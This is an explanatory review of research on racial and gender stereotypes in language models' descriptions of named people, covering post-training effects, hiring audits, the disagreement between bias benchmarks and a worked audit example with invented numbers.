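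The first three steps test agreement across names, and the fourth tests whether the model uses the encoded information. In the invented example, "shy" has a probability of 0.020 after one name and 0.008 after another. If the direction carries the stereotype, an edit of normal size along it should bring the first probability most of the way down to 0.008. If the hidden states differ but the edit has no effect, the information is present along that direction but the model doesn't use it there. Edits of the same size along random directions would show whether any disturbance has a similar effect, and testing the edit on names not used to calculate it would show whether the result generalises.

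Sampling would require the most computation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.020 and 0.008 for one pair of names, a researcher would need about 1,500 continuations for each name. Averaging over many names reduces the number needed for each one. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment for every model, since the four that An and colleagues tested differed in how closely their representations followed the gender of a name.

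## Does post-training remove stereotypes from descriptions?

Most people read only descriptions from post-trained models. A model learns its associations with names during pretraining, and post-training may change those associations or only affect when they appear. Researchers have proposed three accounts of what post-training does.

Under the *removal* account, training on preferred answers weakens the stereotypes themselves, so gaps between groups should shrink on every kind of test, including those developers never trained for. Under the *hiding* account, a model learns to reject a stereotype that a question states openly, but the stereotype still shapes its answers to less direct questions. Under the *overcorrection* account, post-training pushes a few closely watched judgements past equality, so that the model favours groups it would otherwise have disadvantaged. Other judgements stay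 much as they were.

Post-training can both hide stereotypes and overcorrect for them in the same model, since both accounts predict uneven results. But all three accounts are claims about how post-training changes a model, and most studies test only the finished model.

### Rejecting a stereotype and still using it

The view that post-training hides stereotypes draws on psychology. People who endorse equality often still show stereotyped associations in the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly they react to pairs of concepts. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) adapted the test to language models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. For example, a model might have to match the names John and Sara with words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". Most of the models passed direct tests of bias but still produced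 stereotyped associations.

The test gives a model no information except the names, so matching "kitchen" with Sara may show only that the model has learned the stereotype. *Could you be wrong* (2025) tested a follow-up question as a remedy and found that ChatGPT immediately identified the bias in its own associations. A model that can do this has learned both the stereotype and that people object to it, but it may or may not apply the stereotype when describing someone.

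*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* repeated the test with medical material. On a scale where 0 means no bias, the average score was 0.38, and race had the highest category average, 0.61. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. More capable models may absorb more stereotypes, but a model that does the task badly and answers almost at random will also score near zero.

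In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) extended the argument from names and group labels to dialect. Social scientists had argued that racism in the United States became subtler after the civil rights movement. Hofmann and colleagues found a similarly subtle prejudice in language models against speakers of African American English, one that tests for open racism would miss.

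### One name and 39 judgements

Petter Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, from March 2026, is the broadest test with names. Törnberg put 200 first names into 211 short self-introductions, such as one by a person who enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. There were 40 names each for white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab people, half women's and half men's. Nineteen post-trained models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then gave about four million yes-or-no answers to 39 questions about the person, such as whether they were aggressive or hireable.

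Each matched-name test compared a white-associated name with a minority-associated name of the same gender. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for the minority name minus the share for the white name. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the 19 models.

| Names | Judgement | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction | Models where the gap was significant after correction |
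|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Aggressive | +1.2 | 18 | 1 |
| Black | Gossipy | +1.9 | 18 | 2 |
| Black | Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 | 7 |
| Black | Hireable | +3.1 | 19 | 0 |
| Asian | Intelligent | +4.3 | 17 | 4 |
| Asian | Confident | −3.6 | 18 | 3 |
| Hispanic | Poor | +2.2 | 18 | 1 |
| Arab | Angry | −2.4 | 18 | 3 |
| Arab | Hireable | +7.6 | 19 | 12 |

Most of these gaps are small. Testing 19 models on 39 judgements for four groups takes 2,964 tests, and about 148 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After a correction for this, 116 gaps (3.9%) were significant.

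The other gaps could still be real despite the low count. The reported totals imply about 750 pairs of texts per judgement and group for most models. If a model gave different answers to a fifth of those pairs, its gap would have a standard error of about 1.6 points (√(0.2/750)), so a true gap of 3 points would seldom remain significant after the correction. Averaging 19 models cuts the standard error to about 0.4 points, which makes a gap of 3.1 points hard to attribute to chance.

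However, all the models were given the same names, so any quirk in the lists would skew their results in the same direction. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest an older generation than Madison or Kristen on the white list. The Arab men's names include Rajesh, which is Indian, and Alain, which is French. The agreement among 18 of 19 models is therefore good evidence that these lists produce the gap, but weaker evidence that race causes it.

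Törnberg regards hireability as an exception to a general pattern of penalties, and suggests that developers put pressure on this judgement because it is the easiest to audit. Anyone can compare the scores a model gives the same résumé under the names Lakisha and Emily. The results for Black names fit this explanation well. People with these names score lower on self-discipline but higher on hireability, which is hard to explain unless something other than the model's assessment of their character drives the hiring answer.

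Other results fit less well. Hispanic names received no advantage in hiring (the average gap was −0.1 points), although a correction aimed at discrimination by name should presumably cover them too. Ratings besides hireability also contradicted familiar prejudices, since the models rated people with Arab names as less angry and people with Hispanic names as more intelligent.

### Much larger gaps for dialect

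In a second experiment, Törnberg removed the names and changed the dialect. Each of 35 short texts had a version in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English with the same content. The models judged the African American Vernacular English version to have a professional tone 77 percentage points less often on average, and its writer to be educated 69 points less often. Of 304 tests, 121 were significant after correction.

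Part of this contrast comes from the questions. Those about professional tone concern the writing itself, which a change of dialect alters much more than a change of one name. Judgements about the person are a fairer comparison. The models rated writers of the dialect version as hireable 30.5 points less often and as intelligent 17.9 points less often. A Black-associated name slightly raised the hireability rating, while a Black-associated dialect lowered it by about ten times as much.

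This result is what we would expect if post-training hides stereotypes rather than removing them, and hides them better for names than for dialect. But the experiment didn't test another non-standard dialect, such as a rural white one. It therefore can't separate a penalty for sounding Black from a penalty for using non-standard English, though either would put many Black writers at a disadvantage.

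### Overcorrection in hiring

Résumé tests provide more direct evidence of overcorrection. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. Some of the names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's lists. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white-associated names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-associated names. Nine of them favoured Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of models.

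The gender results were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, but 10 of the 12 later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues see a progression in OpenAI's models, from a preference for white names in GPT-3.5, to a slight preference for Black names in GPT-4o mini (0.61 points), to no clear preference in GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026. They suggest that post-training first overcorrected and then improved. That is plausible, but these are three different models, and OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data. The evidence for a reversal also depends on one model from 2023, GPT-3.5.

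Averaging results for men and women can hide opposite effects of race. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit using more than 360,000 randomised résumés, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women.

Questions about pay give the clearest sign that overcorrection is selective. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated a candidate with a woman's name as more qualified than the same candidate with a man's name, and were up to three times as likely to hire her. They still recommended paying her less, with some models recommending about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for the man. If post-training had removed the association between women and lower-paid work, the recommended salary should have risen along with the rating.

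These preferences also appear outside American settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models scored women higher than men when reading Japanese résumés, and traced the effect mainly to the name. The paper notes that its design cannot show that post-training is the cause.

### More women, still described differently

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) studied written descriptions rather than hiring decisions. They separated who appears in the descriptions from how the model portrays those people. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. They then used a program to sort the texts by pronouns and titles such as "Ms." or "Mr."

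For most occupations, including many that men dominate, the models wrote about women at a higher rate than women's real share of the job. The two newer models did so more than GPT-3.5. Judged only by how often women appeared, the models had reversed the old stereotype that professionals are men.

To compare the content, Mickel and colleagues also generated texts with the gender stated, such as a persona of an engineer "who is a woman". For each job they found the words that distinguished women's texts from men's, using a modified version of the word comparison in Marked Personas. This gave four lists of words, two from prompts that stated a gender and two from prompts that didn't. They then measured how close the lists were, with each word represented by a word2vec vector:

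CH(C, T) = average, over the words in C, of the distance to the nearest word in T

score = CH(C, words for stated women) − CH(C, words for stated men)

C is the list from texts in which the model chose the gender. Suppose the words in the women's texts lie at an average distance of 0.30 from the nearest word for stated women and 0.45 from the nearest word for stated men. The score is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, so the model describes these women much as it does when the prompt asks for a woman. A positive score means the words are closer to those for stated men.

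In every occupation and model that could be compared, the score was negative for women's texts and positive for men's. Words related to empathy, yoga, inspiration and diversity marked women across many jobs, and words related to sport marked men. The contrast was significantly stronger in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5.

The score shows that the difference doesn't depend on mentioning gender in the prompt, but it isn't a pure measure of stereotyping. The researchers removed pronouns from the lists, but one group of words that marked women contained "woman" and "female", which would pull the score in the expected direction even though those words don't describe character. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-4o mini, so Mickel and colleagues could not confirm why women became more common.

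### Personas from newer models

If post-training were steadily removing stereotypes, newer models should tie people's identities less closely to their jobs and interests. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Imagine People* with the Persona Brainstorm Audit. They asked 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral to brainstorm "20 diverse user profiles" at a time, each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest, and collected 10,000 profiles per model.

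For each pairing of an identity with a social attribute, such as gender with occupation, they calculated Cramér's V:

V = √[χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1))]

Here n is the number of profiles, and k and r are the numbers of categories in the two attributes. The chi-squared statistic, χ², measures how far the counts are from those expected if the attributes were unrelated. V is 0 if gender and occupation are unrelated and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. For example, if a model writes profiles of 100 women, 60 of them nurses and 40 engineers, and 100 men, 40 of them nurses and 60 engineers, V is 0.2.

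Cao and colleagues rescaled V so that a score above 1 exceeds the conventional threshold for a large effect, then averaged the scores across 16 pairings. Among OpenAI's main models, the average fell from 0.803 for GPT-3.5 to 0.707 for GPT-4 and 0.678 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.838 for GPT-4.1 and 0.950 for GPT-5. Only GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than GPT-5, at 0.969. Associations were strongest in pairings that included names, and the strongest was between name and occupation. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes did not significantly improve the score for any pairing.

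These results suggest that post-training does not steadily remove stereotypes, but V does not distinguish associations that match a stereotype from those that reverse it. In the invented example, a model that described 60 of the men as nurses and 60 of the women as engineers would also score 0.2. A model that reuses a few stock characters, each with a fixed name and job, will score high even if none of them fits a stereotype. GPT-5's profiles may therefore be more stereotyped than GPT-4o's, or just more repetitive.

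Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten newer models, released between April 2025 and June 2026. They showed each model phrases in a child's style, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and asked for the writer's name, age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed masculine phrases to girls more often than feminine phrases to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference.

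GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 treated boys and girls alike but still followed stereotypes, assigning dolls to girls as regularly as they assigned action figures to boys. Roughly nine in ten of their answers matched the stereotype for both kinds of phrase, though three of the 20 phrases in each set stated the gender outright. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is the newest model in any of these studies, so later releases may behave differently.

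### The same model before and after post-training

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made one of the few direct comparisons between pretrained and post-trained versions of a model, Llama 3 70B. When they asked how much the model agreed that "black" is related to things such as a revolver, post-training cut biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", post-training raised biased answers from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random matching would give 50%.

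Sun and colleagues traced the increase to how the model represents "black" and "white". In the matching task, the hidden states of the post-trained version of the smaller Llama 3 8B represented the words mainly as colours, while those of the pretrained version remained ambiguous between colour and race. They suggest that the model's safeguards activate only when it detects that race is involved. When they replaced those hidden states with ones from a text plainly about race, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

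This is the best evidence that post-training hides stereotypes, but it does not apply straightforwardly to names. When the matching task used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained 70B model gave biased answers 38.5% of the time. A rate below 50% means it linked the unfavourable words more often with the white names, which looks more like overcorrection than hiding. If Sun and colleagues are right about the safeguards, the result for a name should depend on whether the model recognises it as a racial cue, which models often fail to do.

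*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared the hiring decisions of ten pretrained models with those of their post-trained versions. The prompts stated each candidate's race, gender and disability instead of using names. Post-training increased the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%. These percentages are large because the initial advantages were small. The reported figures imply that the pretrained models chose women about 3% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates about 2% more often than otherwise identical white candidates. After post-training, these gaps grew to about 13% and 10%. Post-training also increased the disadvantage of disabled candidates.

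The pretrained models were also barely doing the task, since qualifications explained almost none of their choices. Post-training raised the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. A model that hardly distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones has little opportunity to favour anyone, so its small gaps are poor evidence that it lacked a preference. Post-training may have brought out an association that was already there. Even so, the finished models' preference for Black candidates is the reverse of what employers show in field experiments, so better imitation of employers alone would not explain it.

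Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, came closest to testing descriptions. They had the published versions of OLMo 3 7B from every training stage write short narratives about people in 15 jobs. When the prompt didn't specify gender, the odds that the model wrote about a woman, compared with the pretrained model, were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferences, and 3.14 times as high after training on checkable problems.

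Multiplying the odds by 3.14 changes the share of women far more in some jobs than in others. A model that made 30% of its chefs women would now make about 57% of them women, but a 1% share among carpenters would rise only to about 3%. The finished OLMo 3 therefore wrote about women more often overall, while the jobs that men dominate remained the least likely to go to a woman. Gadhia and colleagues report that Thaler and colleagues found something similar in the first OLMo, where post-training reduced the imbalance but preserved the stereotypes about jobs.

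Two details make it harder to attribute the change to post-training. In a preliminary check of 84 jobs, the pretrained OLMo 3 already gave nearly all of them a higher share of women than the real workforce has, so some of the tilt came before post-training. The pretrained model also received an unfinished first-person text to continue, while the later versions received an instruction, so the first jump in the odds combines any effect of training with the effect of changing the prompt. The three later versions shared a prompt, but their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

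The same problem affects the results on tone. When the prompt stated the gender, regard fell sharply after post-training for both women and men, though slightly less for women. But the post-trained versions were told to cover the person's challenges, which could lower regard without any change in the model's associations.

There is also some evidence that post-training removes stereotypes. In OpenAI's study of users' names, the finished models gave harmful gender stereotypes several times less often than versions from before reinforcement learning. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* found no measurable gap in the open-weight models it tested, although early generative models had shown one. It describes this as a result about one task, not about the models. Newer models also pass many direct tests of stereotyping. But removal cannot be the whole explanation,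 because the same kinds of model still recommend lower pay for women and describe women and men in different words. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning generally raised the expertise in models' answers but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged.

The evidence suggests that post-training partly hides stereotypes in descriptions of named people and partly overcorrects for them. It seems to change things that are easy to count, such as how many women appear or which candidate gets the interview, more than the traits associated with each group. The evidence is stronger for gender than for race, because the before-and-after studies of race used stated labels or matching tasks instead of written descriptions. OLMo 3's published versions would allow a direct test with race-associated names if every version received the same prompt, such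 as the opening of a sentence, which a pretrained model can also continue.

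## Can descriptions be used to score and compare models for harm?

Post-training changes some outputs more than others, so a model's bias score depends heavily on the task used in the test. This is a problem for anyone choosing a model by its score. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and buyers increasingly ask which model does best on a fairness test, as Guey, Bougault and colleagues report in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026).

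A bias score can support four kinds of claim, some much harder to establish than others. The easiest is that a difference exists, for instance between a model's descriptions of women and men, which takes only enough names and samples to rule out chance. A claim about the direction of the difference is harder, because the model has to disfavor the same group when the wording or the task changes. Ranking models requires scores precise enough to tell them apart, and other reasonable tests have to put them in roughly the same order. A claim about harm needs evidence that people fare worse, or object more, when the score is higher.

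### Ten bias tests on ten models

Guey and colleagues ran ten bias tests on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. All the tests concerned gender and jobs, with 12 to 40 questions each. The researchers converted the results to a common scale, where positive scores mean a model favours men or follows the stereotype and negative scores mean it favours women.

The table shows eight of the tests. "Average size" ignores the sign of each model's score, while "average direction" keeps it. Reliability measures whether a test would rank the models the same way with new questions.

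| Test | What the model does | Average size | Average direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Writes personas | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers an opinion survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
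| Reference Letters | Writes letters of reference | 0.14 | −0.04 | Negative |
| BOLD | Continues a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | Negative |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about named people | 0.04 | 0.00 | Negative |

The other two tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, use direct questions about stereotypes, and newer models nearly always give a neutral answer such as "unknown" or "equal". On BiasAsker, the median model answered "equal" 98% of the time, though Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45% of the time. The same models had their highest average score when writing personas, so a score near zero on these two tests is poor evidence about a model's descriptions.

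Guey and colleagues conclude that all eight tests in the table detect bias, because the 95% confidence interval for each average size excludes zero. This standard is too easy to meet, since a size can't be negative and random error alone would push the average above zero. On Discrim-Eval, for example, the models' small scores were in different directions and cancelled out. The evidence is much better for the first five tests, where the average direction kept its sign in at least 95% of random resamples of the questions. Every model had a positive score for personas, from 0.16 for GPT-5.2 to 0.75 for Mistral Large.

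### Agreement between rankings

To find out whether the tests agreed about which models were most biased, Guey and colleagues calculated Kendall's W:

W = 12S / [m² × (n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of tests and n is the number of models. Each model's total is the sum of its ranks across the tests, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If three tests all rank three models in the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, S is 18, and W is 1. If each model instead comes first once, second once and third once, every total is 6 and W is 0.

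W was 0.07 for the eight tests (p = 0.83), so the tests agreed no better than chance. Random rankings would give a W of about 0.12 on average, and W would have to exceed 0.23 to be significant.

A buyer who wanted the least biased model would choose GPT-5.2 based on its personas, but Mistral Large based on the hiring test. GPT-5.2 strongly favoured women in hiring, with a score of −0.62, while Mistral Large favoured neither gender, despite having the highest score for personas.

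Claude Sonnet 4 refused every hiring question, so the ranking covers only nine models. Refusing to choose between two people based on their names is arguably the right response, and Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately. If an auditor counted them as neutral answers, a model could improve its rank by refusing more often.

The results for social class were similar, with a W of 0.10. For age, W was 0.32, which was significant, but only seven models had complete results. The agreement was no longer significant after the researchers removed the tests on which models hardly differed. They did not test race, because newer models answer the direct questions about it neutrally.

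### Noisy tests or different kinds of bias

The rankings might disagree because the models are too similar for short tests to separate, or because the tests measure different things. To distinguish these explanations, Guey and colleagues first estimated each test's reliability. They split its questions into halves, correlated the models' scores on the two halves, and corrected for each half being shorter than the full test. The highest estimates were 0.57 for WinoBias and 0.56 for the hiring test, but the estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.97 for the hiring test and from −0.20 to 0.97 for Marked Personas.

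They then added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B. With this wider range of models, the reliability of Marked Personas rose from 0.39 to 0.71, and that of BiasLab from 0.11 to 0.22. But the tests still agreed with each other no better than chance, both across all 16 models (W = 0.13) and among the six added models alone (W = 0.11). Only two of the six tests used in this check rated the added models as more biased than the newer ones.

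Guey and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests measure different kinds of bias. That may well be true, but noise could explain much of the disagreement. Two unreliable tests correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing, because their expected correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Marked Personas and BiasLab, that limit is about 0.40 (√(0.71 × 0.22)), even with all 16 models. The check did not include the two most reliable tests, the hiring test and WinoBias.

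Longer tests would help. A standard formula estimates how many times longer a test must be to reach a chosen reliability, where r is its current reliability:

length multiple = target × (1 − r) / [r × (1 − target)]

Marked Personas would need about 248 questions instead of 40, or 6.2 times as many, to reach a reliability of 0.8. BiasLab would need about 1,000. These projections are rough because the reliability estimates are so uncertain. Guey and colleagues also rebuilt all ten tests and have not yet checked their versions against the originals.

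Even a large test can leave the ranking of models unclear. Giskard had 23 models each write 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, using prompts that stated one attribute of the main character. The number of harmful associations per model ranged from about 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, but the differences between developers were not statistically conclusive. Roughly half the harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages, so a ranking based on English stories might not hold in Hindi or Dutch.

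### Opposite directions

In the gender tests, the models' personas and pronoun guesses tended to follow male stereotypes, but the models favoured women when they had to choose a candidate. The contrast was even greater for class, where the personas mildly followed stereotypes but the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. This resembles the reversal in résumé tests, where newer models often favour the groups that employers disadvantage.

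The pattern does not hold across all writing and decision tasks. Reference letters are also free writing, but their scores had no stable direction. Discrim-Eval involves decisions, but its average was zero. The hiring test followed the age stereotype by favouring younger candidates. The common scale also treats favouring men and following a stereotype as the same direction, although a model can do one without the other.

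The way a prompt signals race or gender can also change the direction of the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compared results from names, explicit labels, dialect and earlier conversations. The result from a single type of cue contradicted the direction found with most of the others in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Results from names rarely did, so names are a comparatively safe choice for judging direction.

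### From probabilities to labels of harm

A consistent difference may still be harmless. Giskard asked 247 people in the UK to rate the associations it had found, with about eight people rating each. Only 15% of the associations had a median rating that counted as harmful. The rest included links few people would object to, such as older characters being retired. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a study of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, compared people's harm ratings with bias scores from 13 models that process Dutch. The correlation never exceeded 0.12, so the stereotypes people considered most harmful were hardly more likely to produce high scores.

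Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, used no human judges and defined types of harm in terms of probabilities. ClinicalBERT is a pretrained language model that predicts missing words in medical notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from real hospital notes, inserted labels such as "Black female", and compared the probability of a missing word with its probability for a white man:

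score = log P(word, given the sentence and group) − log P(word, given the sentence and "white male")

In Soetan's framework, *stereotyping* means that the probability reflects group associations that clinical evidence does not support. *Erasure* means the model systematically under-represents an attribute for the group, and *demeaning* means its wording frames the group negatively.

The findings do not support these labels. ClinicalBERT gave "agitated" a lower probability for Black patients than for white men, and a higher one for Hispanic and Asian men. Soetan calls the whole pattern demeaning, but describing Black patients as agitated less often hardly frames them negatively. Soetan also counts the lower probability of "confused" for Hispanic patients as erasure, but could just as easily have counted a higher probability as stereotyping or demeaning. If a difference in either direction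 confirms harm, the labels add nothing to the finding that a difference exists. Soetan would have to show that the model misses confusion in Hispanic patients who are confused to establish erasure.

The results for "requested", "agreed" and "declined" are more coherent, since all three words were less probable for Black patients of both genders. Soetan argues that this portrays them as having less control over their care. This is plausible, but a clinician or patient reading the notes might not notice any difference.

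The paper also has statistical problems. The tables list 17 significant results, but the total given in the text is 32. Soetan reports that all 17 remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the largest p-values are 0.050, which could pass only if the correction covered just those 17 results. The word lists and groups allow up to 119 comparisons, of which about six would be significant by chance. Seventeen is well above six, so some of the differences are probably real, but it isn't clear which.

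Soetan's claim that ClinicalBERT mostly contradicts its training text is weaker still. The word rates given for Hispanic patients' notes are all multiples of about 4.17 per 10,000 words, as they would be if the notes totaled only 2,400 words and each multiple were a single occurrence. In a sample that small, one more use of "agitated" could have changed the comparison.

### Whether biased descriptions predict unequal treatment

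Another way to justify a claim of harm would be to show that models with more biased descriptions also treat people worse. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024), an early study of advice, makes this link seem likely. The researchers asked GPT-4 for figures such as an opening offer to a seller or a candidate's chance of winning an election, running each of 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names. In most scenarios, GPT-4 gave less favourable figures for names associated with Black people and women, and the least favourable for names associated with Black women.

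In Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), Nyarko gives an example in which GPT-4 suggested offering about $150 for a used bicycle to sellers with white-sounding names and $75 to those with Black-sounding names. The scenario was meant to reveal assumptions about wealth. When GPT-4 was asked about houses, its answers sometimes included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

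But the gap depended on what else the prompt contained. When Salinas and colleagues added an estimated value for the bicycle, car or house, the suggested offers became almost identical. Other details, such as the size and location of a house, sometimes increased the gap. The chess scenario, designed to test assumptions about intelligence, showed a gender gap but no racial gap. The study paired every Black-associated first name with the surname Washington and every white-associated one with Becker, so the surnames may explain some of the difference. It tested models from 2023 and 2024, so it is evidence of how such bias can arise, not of how current models behave.

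*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, the most recent audit (November 2026), found almost no significant differences by race or sex. Young and Matthews had models rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decide whether to offer opioids. They changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or suggested with a name. The larger of their two experiments covered 17 models in 24 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning switched on and some without. Of 1,386 comparisons with a white man, none was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant after correcting only within a configuration, and all six favoured Black patients.

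Young and Matthews also tested whether any difference was too small to matter, since a study can miss a real effect. On 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise, and in the least certain comparison the data ruled out only differences above about 16 percentage points. The choice of model seemed to matter far more than the patient. White men received the higher opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's responses and 93% of another's.

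One of their results shows how an audit can mislead if it uses only one name for a group. Gemma 3 12B gave patients called Greg Baker an average rating of 7.67, the lowest of the 16 names. Patients from the other groups scored an average of 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker, but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh, the second white man. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the study would have seemed to show that the model took white men's pain less seriously.

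Of the 12 models in the Persona Brainstorm Audit, GPT-4.1 mini had the strongest links between identities and social attributes. Yet none of its results in the pain study, which did not ask for descriptions, was significant after correction. This is only one model on two very different tasks, but it is consistent with the results for Chilean surnames in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*. There, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but gave applicants with elite and ordinary surnames almost identical average scores.

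*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* provides the main evidence on the other side. Its word association test predicted biased decisions better than an embedding-based measure did. But the decisions closely resembled the associations. In one case, a model that might link Julia with weddings and Ben with offices had to choose one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. The decisions also compared two people, a format the researchers chose because psychologists had found it more likely to reveal bias. The study supports predictions about closely related choices, but not about decisions about loans or doses of medicine.

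Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how to make a null result more convincing. They planted artificial disparities in medical rankings to check that their method would find them. The method recovered a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. In the real data, candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, comparable to or larger than any effect of race or gender.

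Even a bias score based on a model's own ratings may not predict who gets a job. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, had ten models rate job candidates and then simulated hiring the top scorers. The difference between two groups' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with the difference in their hiring rates. In an invented example, one group's ratings are 9, 5 and 4 and another's are 6, 6 and 6. Both groups average 6, but if there is only one job, it goes to the candidate rated 9. A measure based on how often a candidate from one group outscored a candidate from the other had a correlation of 0.86 with the difference in hiring rates.

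None of these studies scored a model's descriptions of people with race-associated names and then tested whether the scores predicted how the model treated those people, so a description score is not yet a measure of discrimination.

### A small audit with invented numbers

Suppose a publisher wants to use a model to write character sketches for schoolbooks. An auditor wants to know whether the model portrays women differently depending on whether their names are associated with Black or white people. The numbers in this example are invented.

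The auditor starts with 100 first names per group, matched on popularity, age and number of tokens. The auditor then drops any name that either people or the model fail to connect with the intended group, which leaves 60 per group. The auditor uses no surnames, so a single surname cannot account for the result.

Next, the auditor writes five prompts that resemble the publisher's real requests, such as "Write three sentences introducing a character called [NAME]." Each prompt contains one name and does not mention race or fairness, so that it doesn't look like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran had earlier asked models to compare identical applications. When they showed models those requests and asked what they were for, the models identified them as bias tests 89% of the time.

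The model writes ten sketches for every name and prompt, or 3,000 per group. Before reading any, the auditor lists 20 traits to look for. Two people then code a sample of the sketches with the names removed, and a classifier that agrees well with them codes the rest. To find unanticipated themes, the auditor runs a log-odds comparison on half the names and tests any new theme on the other half.

| Trait | Sketches with Black-associated names | Sketches with white-associated names | p-value |
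|---|---|---|---|
| Overcoming hardship | 18% | 11% | Below 0.0001 |
| Being loud | 4% | 2.5% | 0.02 |
| Being kind | 41% | 43% | 0.40 |

Sketches for the same name tend to resemble one another, so the auditor calculates a hardship rate for each name and compares those rates. If the rates have a standard deviation of 9 points in each group, the 7-point gap in hardship has a standard error of 1.6 points (9 × √(2/60)) and a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 10 points. Treating all 6,000 sketches as independent would give a standard error of only 0.9 points.

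If there were no real differences on any of the 20 traits and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The auditor therefore divides 0.05 by 20 and requires a p-value below 0.0025. Hardship meets this threshold but loudness doesn't, so the report lists loudness as unresolved. Morla and colleagues warn that measures of the spread between several groups also need a correction, or noise may be mistaken for bias. Among eight groups with no real differences, the gap between the highest and lowest is typically about 2.5 times as large as the gap between two such groups.

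To test the method itself, the auditor also splits the white-associated names into random halves and finds a 1-point gap between them, well within chance. The auditor then takes the 3,000 sketches with white-associated names and adds a sentence about hardship to 150 that did not mention it. The measured rate rises by about 5 points, as it should. The original gap appears with all five prompts and ranges from 5 to 9 points.

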